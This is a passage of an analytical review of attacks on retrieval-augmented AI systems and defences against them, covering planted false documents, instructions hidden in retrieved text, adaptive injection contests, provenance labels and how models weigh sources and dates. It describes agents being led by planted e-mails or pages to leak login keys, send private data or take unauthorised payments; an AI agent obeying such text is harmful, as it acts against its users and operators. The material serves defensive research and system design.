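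Qian tested a voting defence of this type. It reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Adding keyword search and a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, lowered it to 21.3% but made the system 11 times slower. When Qian tuned the planted texts against the reranker, the success rate with the reranker alone rose from 46.8% to 51.2%. Qian didn't test an attacker who adapts to the vote.

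Reading passages separately can also lower accuracy. Bin Munir and colleagues found that a simplified version of RobustRAG held the attack's success rate to 1% on HotpotQA, but only 5% of its answers were correct. In a smaller test of 30 questions, a different setting had 3% attack success and 67% correct answers. The 5% result may not be representative, because they could not reproduce it with the original setting or explain why. But some loss of accuracy is expected on HotpotQA, since its questions require a model to combine passages. Zhang and colleagues also found that reading passages separately markedly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA when there was no attack, although it was effective against their two-part attack because the model never received both halves together.

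ReliabilityRAG, another method with a guarantee, looks for contradictions among the passages and keeps a large consistent set. It reduced the success rate of the two-part attack from 88% to 56.5% on Natural Questions, but only from 90% to 79% on HotpotQA. Neither planted passage openly contradicts the true one, so comparing passages in pairs reveals few contradictions.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

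If a false answer reaches a user, the operator needs to find the document that caused it. RAGForensics uses a language model to identify which retrieved texts caused an answer that somebody has reported as wrong. RAGOrigin also traces a misleading answer to particular texts in the database. These methods can help clean a corpus, but somebody has to notice the error first, and by then other users may have acted on it.

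*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that checks retrieved passages before the model answers. TRACE calculates which words in each passage most influence the model, and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several passages. At its most sensitive setting, it caught more than 90% of *PoisonedRAG* attacks, which plant five texts per question, on nearly all the models tested. The recurring words also revealed the attacker's intended answer about 90% of the time on two of the question sets and more than 70% of the time on HotpotQA.

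TRACE can also give false alarms when true documents agree. At a more balanced setting, with three models, it caught 88% of attacks and gave false alarms on 13% of clean retrievals. Chen and colleagues then collected 17 cases in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and the false alarm rate in these cases was 39%. A well-run collection may contain many such cases, for example when a policy, a staff handbook and a training page all give the same hotel limit.

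Even the ordinary rate of false alarms would be a burden where attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 retrieved a planted set of documents, the balanced setting would give about 131 false alarms and 0.9 real ones per 1,000 questions, so roughly one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE for initial screening, with further checks before anything is blocked. They have not validated it against single planted texts, which can't produce a pattern across documents. An attacker could evade it by planting only one text, though the attack might then succeed less often.

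### How much the design of the test matters

Several groups have run the *PoisonedRAG* attack in their own conditions. The results below are for Natural Questions with no defence.

| Experiment | Planted texts per question | Passages given to the model | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 5 | PaLM 2 | 97% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | 5 | 50 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% |
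| Qian | 1 | 5 | Llama 2 7B | 48% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 5 | Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 30–46% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% |

The much-quoted 97% is the attack's success rate when planted texts can fill every place in the retrieved results. When they could fill at most a fifth of the places, the attack succeeded less than half the time. The 67% success rate is an exception, since five planted texts can fill only a tenth of 50 places. But in that experiment the retriever found few of the relevant genuine passages even without an attack, so the planted texts, which ranked at the top, had little competition near them.

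Researchers also count successes differently. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. Qian used that measure too, but also had GPT-4 judge whether the reply endorsed the false answer. For the same run of the *PoisonedRAG* attack, the success rate was 64% by the first measure and 48% by the second, which excludes replies that mention the false answer only to reject it.

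In all of these experiments, the attacker could already write to the corpus. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption by citing an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and by pointing to fake news sites and company insiders. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any particular system would grant such access. The published rates therefore estimate how often a planted text works once it is in the index. An operator would have to multiply them by the chance that the text gets there, which none of these experiments measures.

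In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack studies do not assume that the attacker knows the exact question. They target a range of unknown questions or records, for example by steering the answers to any question about a certain company. But only 2 of the 56 defence studies and 1 of the 15 evaluation studies address attacks this broad. An operator who tests a filter against a fixed list of questions will learn little about how well it stops such attacks.

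*Confundo* (2026) points out that many experiments also use documents so short that the system never splits them, as it would ordinary files. Splitting can separate the part of a planted text that gets it retrieved from the part that contains the claim, which makes earlier attacks much less effective. *Confundo* still concludes that existing tests underestimate the risk, because an attacker can design a text to survive splitting. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that the collection also affects whether an attack works. Planted texts written without regard to the target corpus failed to reach the results in all three attempts, while versions adapted to it succeeded in all three.

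Most of the experiments use small samples, often 100 questions per set. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) is an exception. It uses 1,000 questions per set and a full copy of Wikipedia to test a defence that changes how the model's attention connects the retrieved documents.

### Newer models and agreeing documents

Many of the models in these experiments are years old, and it is unclear whether newer ones resist planted documents better. *Semantic Chameleon* ran 15 attack scenarios on five models. The attack succeeded in 7 with GPT-5.3, 8 with GPT-4o, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. The difference of one scenario between the two GPT models is too small to show progress. The Claude model broke safety rules in only one scenario, so in most of its nine "successes" it acknowledged the planted content without giving harmful instructions.

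Other comparisons give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to their two-part attack, which succeeded on 88% of the Natural Questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with Llama 2 7B. They attribute this to better reasoning, since a model has to connect the two passages to reach the false conclusion. That is plausible, but the models also differ in many ways other than size. *Architecture Matters* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences, systems built on Claude were markedly more resistant than the rest. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five single-text attacks on eight models and concludes that different kinds of attack interact differently with a model's training and existing knowledge. A model that resists one kind may therefore fail against another. In Ahmed and colleagues' stress test with outdated guidance, GPT-5.5, which is newer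 than any GPT model in the scenarios above, abandoned most of its correct medical answers.

Public question sets probably make models look more resistant than they would be with private documents. Qian found that about 18% of the attack's failures involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model kept to what it had learned in training. A model would not have learned an employer's hotel limit in training, so if someone plants a page that gives 300 euros, the only evidence against it is whatever genuine documents the retriever returns.

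The number of those genuine documents may therefore matter a lot, but few experiments vary it directly. The Natural Questions data that Lu and colleagues used has little more than one associated passage per question. Attacks succeeded less often as Qian's corpus grew, which is consistent with additional true passages offering protection, and the voting example shows why they would help. Agreement between documents is limited as evidence, though, because in a voting system several copies of an old hotel limit would outvote the policy that replaced it.

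### Which of the seven conditions would stop a planted text

The documents in these experiments generally had no authors, versions or access rights, so the effect of the seven archival conditions has to be inferred from how the attacks work.

Controlling additions and changes to the corpus would prevent the most attacks, because every attack begins with one. If someone inserts a passage directly into the index, the operator can find it by matching every passage to a source document. A false page that an employee saves to the shared drive would pass that check, as would a stranger's edit to Wikipedia that is still there when the operator copies the page. To catch these, the operator needs someone to approve new documents before ingestion, which is practical for a few hundred policies but not for a company's mail or the open web.

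Requiring competent origin would block many of the texts that get past access controls. If the assistant accepts expense limits only from finance department documents, it will exclude a page planted from another account, however well the page matches the question. The software has to take the issuer from a protected register rather than the document itself, since the texts in *ToxicRAG* name authorities of their own. It also has to check the issuer of every document admitted to that part of the corpus, because a filter that checked only passages stating a hotel limit could miss both halves of a two-part attack. The condition does not protect against a dishonest member of the finance department, and it is hard to apply to subjects that no office is responsible for.

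An authoritative version prevents an attacker from succeeding just by planting more copies of a false claim. If the signed travel policy governs, five planted documents that give a different limit carry no more weight than one. But the software has to retrieve the policy whenever the subject comes up, because the planted documents could otherwise match the question better and keep the policy out of the results. Most questions in the public sets, such as who played a part in a film, have no governing document.

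Identity and unbroken custody would help the operator remove a planted text sooner, though they would not keep it out. Once someone has traced a false answer to a passage, the operator can use the passage's recorded source to find everything else the same account added and remove every copy. Documented copying would make almost no difference, because careful ingestion copies a forgery as faithfully as a genuine page. Context at use would place an unknown author's name beside the planted claim. A reader who checks the citation might notice, but the answer would change only if the model gave that author less weight than the finance director.

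## Experiments with instructions hidden in retrieved documents

A planted document can contain instructions for the model as well as false claims. If the assistant only answers questions, the worst result is a bad answer. But an agent that can send mail, change files or pay invoices may carry out the instructions, and the user who asked an innocent question may never find out.

### Why a model can take a passage for a command

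Most software keeps commands and data apart. A well-built web shop sends its database the command "store this name" separately from the name itself, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it. Language models lack this separation because they receive the instructions, the question and the retrieved passages in one prompt. The software can label a passage "reference material", but the label is only more text in that prompt. Whether the model follows an instruction from the user and ignores a similar one in a supplier's leaflet depends on its training.

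Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues first described the danger in full in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), which Xu and colleagues credit with establishing this path of attack. The attacker only has to put text where the application will retrieve it, and needs no access to the model or the user's conversation. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that software that inspects only the user's messages will miss the attack, and that one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

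### Getting retrieved and getting obeyed

A hidden instruction takes effect only if the retriever fetches the document and the model then obeys it:

P(effect) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed | retrieved)

Many early tests put the hostile text straight in front of the model, so they measured only how the model responded to it, not whether it would be retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They chose 100 questions for each of 11 public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and planted one hostile text per question. Texts that weren't tailored to the question never appeared among the top five results. Tailored texts appeared nearly every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the hardest ones.

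The size of the collection had no visible effect on the attacks. They failed more often when many genuine documents closely matched the question, which also seemed to protect against planted falsehoods. Attackers also did worse if they tailored the text to the wrong embedding model. In one pairing the success rate fell to 10%, though texts tailored to OpenAI's model still appeared in other systems' results 74% of the time on average. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore gives an operator some protection, but an attacker can guess which model it uses.

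Chang and colleagues tested whether models obey planted text by having it order them to answer "Yes" to everything. Most of the 11 open models they tested did so on nearly all the collections. Larger models were no safer, and models tuned to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable. In another test, one planted e-mail led a group of GPT-4o agents to send out secret login keys in about 80% of trials. The attack was similar to one made possible by EchoLeak, a real-world vulnerability. These models are old or small by late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

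A hostile text can also reach a model without having any effect. In *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解* ("The attack surface of RAG explained"), Eric (2026), the blogger who tested a revoked refund policy, ran 15 trials with a small open model. The hostile document was absent in five, present but not retrieved in five, and retrieved in five. The model answered the user's question normally every time, including the five in which it received the instruction. Five trials of one fixed text can't show that the model is safe, but they do show that an attack hasn't necessarily succeeded just because its text appears in a log of what the model received.

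In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of a filter that removes suspicious pages before the model sees them, measuring separately whether hostile pages got through and whether models obeyed them. They used 300 questions about scientific claims and wrote four hostile pages for each, all designed to rank well. Without the filter, 85 to 94% of these pages reached the top ten, depending on the retriever. With it, 14 to 16% did, and the filter wrongly withheld only about 0.6% of genuine results. They then gave 104 of the hostile pages to two small models and could not confirm any case of either model obeying, even without the filter. The experiment therefore shows that the filter reduces exposure, but not that it prevents harm.

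### From fixed tests to attackers who adapt

AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became the most widely used benchmark for testing whether agents obey hidden instructions. It gives an agent an ordinary task and some simple tools, hides a fixed hostile text in one tool's output, and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such fixed texts no longer worked on new frontier models by mid-2025.

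A fixed text is a weak test of a defence because a real attacker can see what failed and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt in this way. According to Kurakin and colleagues, success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%. The project also ran a contest in which people wrote their own attack texts for AgentDojo tasks. An attempt scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

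Two larger contests tested the models of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their operators' rules. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the model. These averages evidently cover only some of the attempts, since only about 3.4% of the 1.8 million succeeded. They still suggest that the models resisted such instructions better when they came from the user than when they came from documents.

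For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 464 people make about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The models acted as agents that handled mail, wrote code or operated a computer, and the hostile text was placed where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in a message or a product review. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so these rates are closer to an upper bound for a single exchange than to an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Concealment matters for a retrieval corpus because readers who check an answer against its citations would find nothing wrong.

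### What repeated attempts change

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker who can place a document in a corpus can often place another one. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. This is too pessimistic for some tasks, because successes cluster in certain scenarios. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. If they had spread their attempts evenly, the formula would predict successes in about 80% of the scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13, or 35%. Still, Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on every model kept growing roughly in proportion to the number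 of attempts.

Attacks that succeeded in the contest succeed much less often on newer models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 45% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, followed 16%. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that by autumn 2026 the rate was below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

They suspected that the test had become too easy and built a harder one. A team of 16 AI agents shares notes while searching for a text that works, with up to 320 tries per scenario. The attacker's goal is a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. For example, a user books a tutoring session, and the hostile text tries to make the model enter some figures in a health tracker. Harmless goals test whether a model ignores instructions that have no authority, since a model might refuse a harmful goal simply because it recognises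 the harm. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the results over 100 scenarios were:

| Model under attack | Attack succeeded within 150 tries | Attack succeeded within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

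The newest Gemini model does far better than the others, and the three open-weight models, all from Chinese developers, have almost no resistance. Doubling the number of tries more than doubled the successes against Gemini 4 Argon. The result also depends on which model searches for the attack texts. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash did the search, almost none of the texts worked on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. An unchanged model could therefore pass a test today and fail one next year.

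The table probably overstates the risk to a deployed product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' usual filters and few attackers get 320 tries with feedback on each. They also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with its filters on, using harmful goals from AgentDojo, a weaker attacker and only 25 tries, and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. Because so many conditions changed at once, it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the filters.

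### What the developers report

The Google test includes no Claude or GPT models, so the main evidence for Claude comes from system cards, the documents in which a developer reports how it tested a new model. Anthropic's June 2026 card reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, the company that organised the second contest. Anthropic's card for the later Mythos 5.1 covers red-teaming by outsiders and separate injection tests for coding, computer use and web browsing.

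Outside readers have drawn different conclusions from the June card. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, highlights a test on coding tasks in which adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticizes the card for reporting this with little emphasis under a reassuring headline. Both readings can be right, because the card rates Mythos 5 better than one earlier model and worse than another on coding and computer-use safety.

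The 0.41% also needs careful interpretation because attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, an attacker who used all 200 might still succeed in many scenarios. An operator choosing a model would learn more from the chance that at least one of a realistic number of attempts succeeds than from the average success rate per attempt.

### Training, detection and design

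Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, typically by showing it documents with embedded commands and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. The progress from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon suggests that models can get much better at this. However, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models with 41,824 attacks, found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injections, but contestants still attacked it successfully in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Operators who can't retrain a model can strengthen its instructions. This was the most effective single measure in *INFUSE*, though it affected how well some models did their ordinary work.

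Detection uses separate software between the retriever and the model, and it works with any model. The filter from Zhou and colleagues removed most hostile pages of known kinds, but they did not test it against attackers who knew about it. Chang and colleagues adapted their attacks to several defences and reliably got past them. Detection software also has to be built for documents, since *INFUSE* found that classifiers made for screening chats did poorly on text embedded in an agent's surroundings.

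Hidden instructions are also harder to detect in a retrieval corpus because genuine documents are full of commands. A travel policy says "submit receipts within 30 days", and a nursing protocol says "stop the infusion if the patient develops a rash". Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms on abstracts of scientific papers, which seldom contain commands. A filter that withholds 0.6% of abstracts could withhold a much larger share of a hospital's protocols, and an assistant that never receives the instruction about the rash could endanger a patient by leaving it out.

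The remaining approach accepts that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits what can happen next. Software outside the model attaches information-flow labels to every piece of text, recording how far the system trusts it, and carries the labels along as the model works. In the simplest version, anything the model derives from several texts takes the lowest label among them:

label(result) = min(label(input₁), …, label(inputₙ))

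Before each action, the software compares the label of the text that prompted the action with the level the action requires. For example, an employee might ask an agent to find the hotel limit and book a room in Lisbon. The employee's request has a high label, and a hotel's web page has a low one. If the page contains an instruction to e-mail the guest's passport details and the model follows it, the proposed e-mail inherits the page's low label. The software then blocks the e-mail without judging whether the instruction looked suspicious.

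If applied strictly, the rule would also block the booking, because the agent read the page to choose the room. Practical designs therefore separate choosing an action from filling in its details. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, works out the steps from the user's request before any untrusted text can influence them. A retrieved page can then supply a price or an address but can't add a step. FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), tracks labels for confidentiality as well as trust, so it can also stop private text from reaching an outsider.

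Labels add a third factor to the earlier formula, the chance that the software permits the action once the model attempts it. If the software reliably forbids an action, the attacker gains nothing from 320 tries or a cleverer text. Training and detection only reduce the first two factors, and both need retesting whenever attackers improve. Dziemian et al. and Kurakin et al. both conclude that training the model isn't enough on its own.

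These defenses make an agent less flexible, because one that fixes its steps in advance can't easily handle a task whose next step depends on what a document says. Users who have to approve every exception may start approving them without reading. Labels can also be wrong, particularly if ingestion gives every file on a shared drive the same label.

### An eighth condition: limited effect

The seven archival conditions cover where a document came from, who vouches for it and how it reached the model, but none of them limits what actions the document can trigger.

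Suppose that in May the finance director e-mailed a colleague, "Please pay the Lisbon hotel's invoice today." The author is known and has authority over payments, nobody has altered the message, and the index keeps its date and thread, so every condition is met. In December, with no attacker involved, an agent retrieves the message while sorting out travel costs, mistakes it for a request to itself, and pays the invoice a second time.

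Archives hold many orders, such as arrest warrants and marching orders, and human readers treat them as records without having to be told not to carry them out. A historian who reads a warrant from 1790 learns that an official ordered an arrest. In Duranti's terms, the warrant may be perfectly reliable, but only as evidence that somebody gave an order to somebody else at a certain time. A model that receives the warrant and the user's request in one stream of text may not distinguish the recorded order from an instruction it should follow.

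A retrieval corpus that serves an agent therefore needs an eighth condition, **limited effect**, under which retrieved text may inform an answer but may not authorise an action. Only the user or the operator's rules may do that. This condition is mandatory in the same sense as the others, because the operator controls the software that carries out actions, even if it has no control over the documents.

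The condition allows tasks in which a user wants the agent to follow a document. An employee who says "set up my laptop using the IT department's checklist" has authorised the steps on that checklist. The software can limit this permission to the named document and the kinds of action the task needs, and ask again before doing anything that can't be undone.

The experiments support the condition less directly for old, honest instructions than for hostile ones, because none of them measured how often an agent acts on a genuine order meant for someone else. The Google test comes closest, since its actions were harmless and gave the model no danger to recognise. But its texts were found through a determined search, and an ordinary e-mail would presumably mislead a good model far less often. Agents would still encounter many more ordinary e-mails, since mailboxes contain thousands of them.

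To check the condition, an operator can list every action the assistant can take and trace what must happen before the software performs each one. If the model's output alone can trigger an action, the condition fails. A useful second test is to plant a document containing a harmless instruction, such as a request to create a calendar entry. If the assistant carries out the instruction, that proves the condition fails, but a pass is only weak evidence that it holds because the successful attacks needed many tries.

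Limiting the effect of retrieved text does not protect the answer itself. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, planted text made models reply "Yes" to every question, which triggered no action that a label could block. The details of an approved action are also exposed. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice on which someone has changed the account number, the payment is authorised but goes to the wrong person. For such details the operator needs a trusted source, like a register of suppliers' bank accounts, so the conditions on competent origin and the authoritative version apply again.

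### Whether controlling who writes would be enough

The eighth condition is largely redundant for a corpus of a few hundred policies that a named office approves one by one. If only authorised people can add documents, and the log shows who added what, hostile instructions should never get into the corpus. If the assistant using it only answers questions, the condition is also met automatically, because there are no actions to authorise.

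The objection fails for collections that outsiders are supposed to write to, such as support tickets and email. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* describes hostile instructions arriving through these channels in a form that human reviewers can't see. The customer who files the ticket is an authorised writer, and the log correctly records their name. The company shouldn't exclude the ticket, because it needs a record of the complaint. It wants to let the customer describe a broken kettle without also letting them issue refunds.

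Authorised staff also bring in outside text. When they paste a supplier's terms into a contract file or save a web page to a project folder, the system treats the words as the employee's own. Strict write controls would have to cover everything staff copy, and no access list does that. They also would not have stopped the second payment to the Lisbon hotel, because the finance director was entitled to write that e-mail.

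Control over who can write to the corpus remains necessary because an agent that ignores instructions in its documents will still repeat false information from them. A forged page that gives the hotel limit as 300 euros does the same damage whether or not the eighth condition holds.

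## Experiments on whether models weigh the source of a document

The condition of context at use requires labels showing who wrote a passage and when, but these labels change an answer only if the retriever, the model or the reader acts on them. A model could receive the signed travel policy and the sales manager's e-mail, each with its author and date, and still answer "200 euros". To test how models treat such labels, researchers give them documents that disagree and vary the stated source, date or writing style.

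### Relevance before credibility

In an early experiment, models mostly followed whichever text matched the question best. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and web pages arguing each side. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to use only those texts. They measured each paragraph's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

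The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made little difference to the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening line that merely said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

The experiment tested five models that are now old, and it left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings. Its documents therefore resemble a corpus whose labels were lost at ingestion, so the experiment doesn't show whether models ignore labels that are present.

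### When the source has a name

Models respond to named sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) asked 13 open-weight models to choose between two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's profession. The people and places were fictional, so the models could not rely on memory. The researchers asked each question with and without named sources and measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

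Real names have similar effects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models chose between two texts with the same meaning but different publishers. The models' choices partly reflected the publishers' expertise. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers. The choices also depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle. Models' stated preferences often differed from their choices, so an operator can't find out which sources a model favours just by asking it.

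Models can choose a worse item when it comes from a source they favour. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers that met a user's requirements. They first identified the websites each model favoured or avoided when items met the same requirements. They then compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, the figure was 2%.

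Song and colleagues swapped the site names on pairs of items without changing the descriptions, to isolate the effect of the label. Models chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried a favoured shop's name. The effect was smaller for hotels and papers.

A prestigious source can also make a false claim more persuasive. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), all four models moved further towards clearly false claims as the stated source became more authoritative. When the source was the World Health Organization, they moved by one to two points on the study's scale. But a more authoritative source moved the models further away from claims phrased in absolute terms.

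Knowing which sources are generally prestigious is of little use inside a company. A model may have learned in training that a government agency usually outranks a stranger, but it can't have learned that the finance department, not the sales department, sets hotel limits. The operator has to supply that information, and specific instructions seem to work better than general ones. Khan and colleagues told models to disregard the source, but this largely failed to stop them from favouring some sources. Song and colleagues found that telling a model that a site's name had no bearing on price changed almost nothing, but telling it that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced its choice of the favoured shop by 7 to 23 points.

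Models' preferences for some sources over others may come partly from training. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from shops with invented names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time, even when the products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models showed almost no preference.

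An operator can check for blind deference with the design used in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), asking each question without a source, then with a source endorsing the right answer, and then with the same source endorsing the wrong one. If a model answers correctly without a source but switches to the wrong answer when the source endorses it, the source's name has overridden the model's correct answer. This test suits public facts. For a private rule, such as a hotel spending limit, the model should follow the office responsible for it, so the operator has to test whether the model follows the right office.

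### Repetition can outweigh standing

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether agreement between weak sources could overcome a strong one. They set one government table against two identical tables from different social media accounts. All 13 models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. Repeating a table from a single account had almost the same effect, 30 points, although it added no new source.

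When the researchers instead printed the table once and listed both accounts above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. An operator could likewise merge duplicate passages and list each copy's source. Merging is harder when the copies differ in wording.

Telling models not to be influenced by repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, and the model kept most of its original ranking of sources. These models had to choose an answer without writing out their reasoning, so current models that reason at length may behave differently. But newer models are not necessarily less affected by repetition. In *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024), repeating evidence made GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 more likely to accept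 it, while several older models barely changed.

### Reading a date and applying it

A recent date can make a passage seem more relevant to a model than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance. They then added invented dates, giving the lowest-ranked passage the date 2025 and each passage above it a date one year earlier than the one below, and had the models rank the passages again. Every model moved newer-looking passages up. The average date of the top ten passages became up to 4.8 years more recent, and one passage moved 95 places. Larger models were less affected, but all seven are old by late 2026. Such a preference would favour the company's recently edited wiki page on travel.

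Sorting by date helps if the dates are right. Ahmed and colleagues, who showed that models need to know when a rule stops applying, also tested software that ranked passages by relevance and recency. It lowered by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned. The benefit became small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document. Models also sometimes identified a document as superseded or uncertain and followed it anyway.

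Official texts that amend one another are harder still. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules issued between 1969 and 2025. Some questions stated the wrong version of a rule, which the model had to reject. The best score on these was 26.7%, while the best average across all the tasks was 68.5%. Models often kept to a confident answer from memory when the official text contradicted it. Ahmed and colleagues saw models make the opposite mistake, giving up correct answers for outdated documents. Telling models always to trust the documents, or always to trust memory, would therefore fix one error and worsen the other.

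The newest version of a document can also be the wrong one for a question about the past. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a study of French tax law, found that systems tended to answer questions about past years with the law now in force. It recommends indexing every version and having the retriever select by the date in the question. A related method, VersionRAG, records how each document changed. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of versioned documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. Selecting the version in software means the model doesn't have to make that choice, which it often gets wrong.

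### Ranking by source

Software can take a source's standing into account before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here λ(s) is the weight of source type s. The weights were chosen by judgement and include 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government documents, 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

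A test of the method used ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the questions. The test is too small to give a reliable estimate, and it favoured the method because every misleading document carried a low-weight label.

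The main version of *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the defence that keeps a large consistent set of passages, uses a source's standing only to break ties. The model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model marks which answers contradict one another. If two consistent sets are equally large, the software chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. In one test on Natural Questions with ten documents, a hidden instruction in the top-ranked document reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 67% to 31% without the defence and from 66% to 60% with it.

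The method was designed for web search, where rank can partly indicate reliability because search companies have spent decades resisting attempts to manipulate it. In a company's vector index, treating rank as a measure of reliability would favor any planted page that repeated the question.

### Three old pages against one policy

Suppose a signed travel policy gives a hotel limit of 150 euros, while three team pages still give the old limit of 120. The policy's similarity to the question is 0.70 and each page's is 0.80, so ordinary retrieval ranks the policy last. If the policy gets Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weight for government documents and the pages get their weight for user-generated content, the scores become 0.63 and 0.32, and the policy ranks first. But if the system passes five passages to the model, the model still receives three statements of the old limit and one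 of the new.

Software could instead add up the weights of the documents behind each answer. This gives different results depending on how it counts them:

| Method | Support for 150 euros | Support for 120 euros | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per document | 1 | 3 | 120 |
| Largest consistent set (ReliabilityRAG) | 1 document | 3 documents | 120 |
| Weights of 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 120 |
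| Weights of 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 150 |
| Weights of 0.90 and 0.40, copies counted once | 0.90 | 0.40 | 150 |

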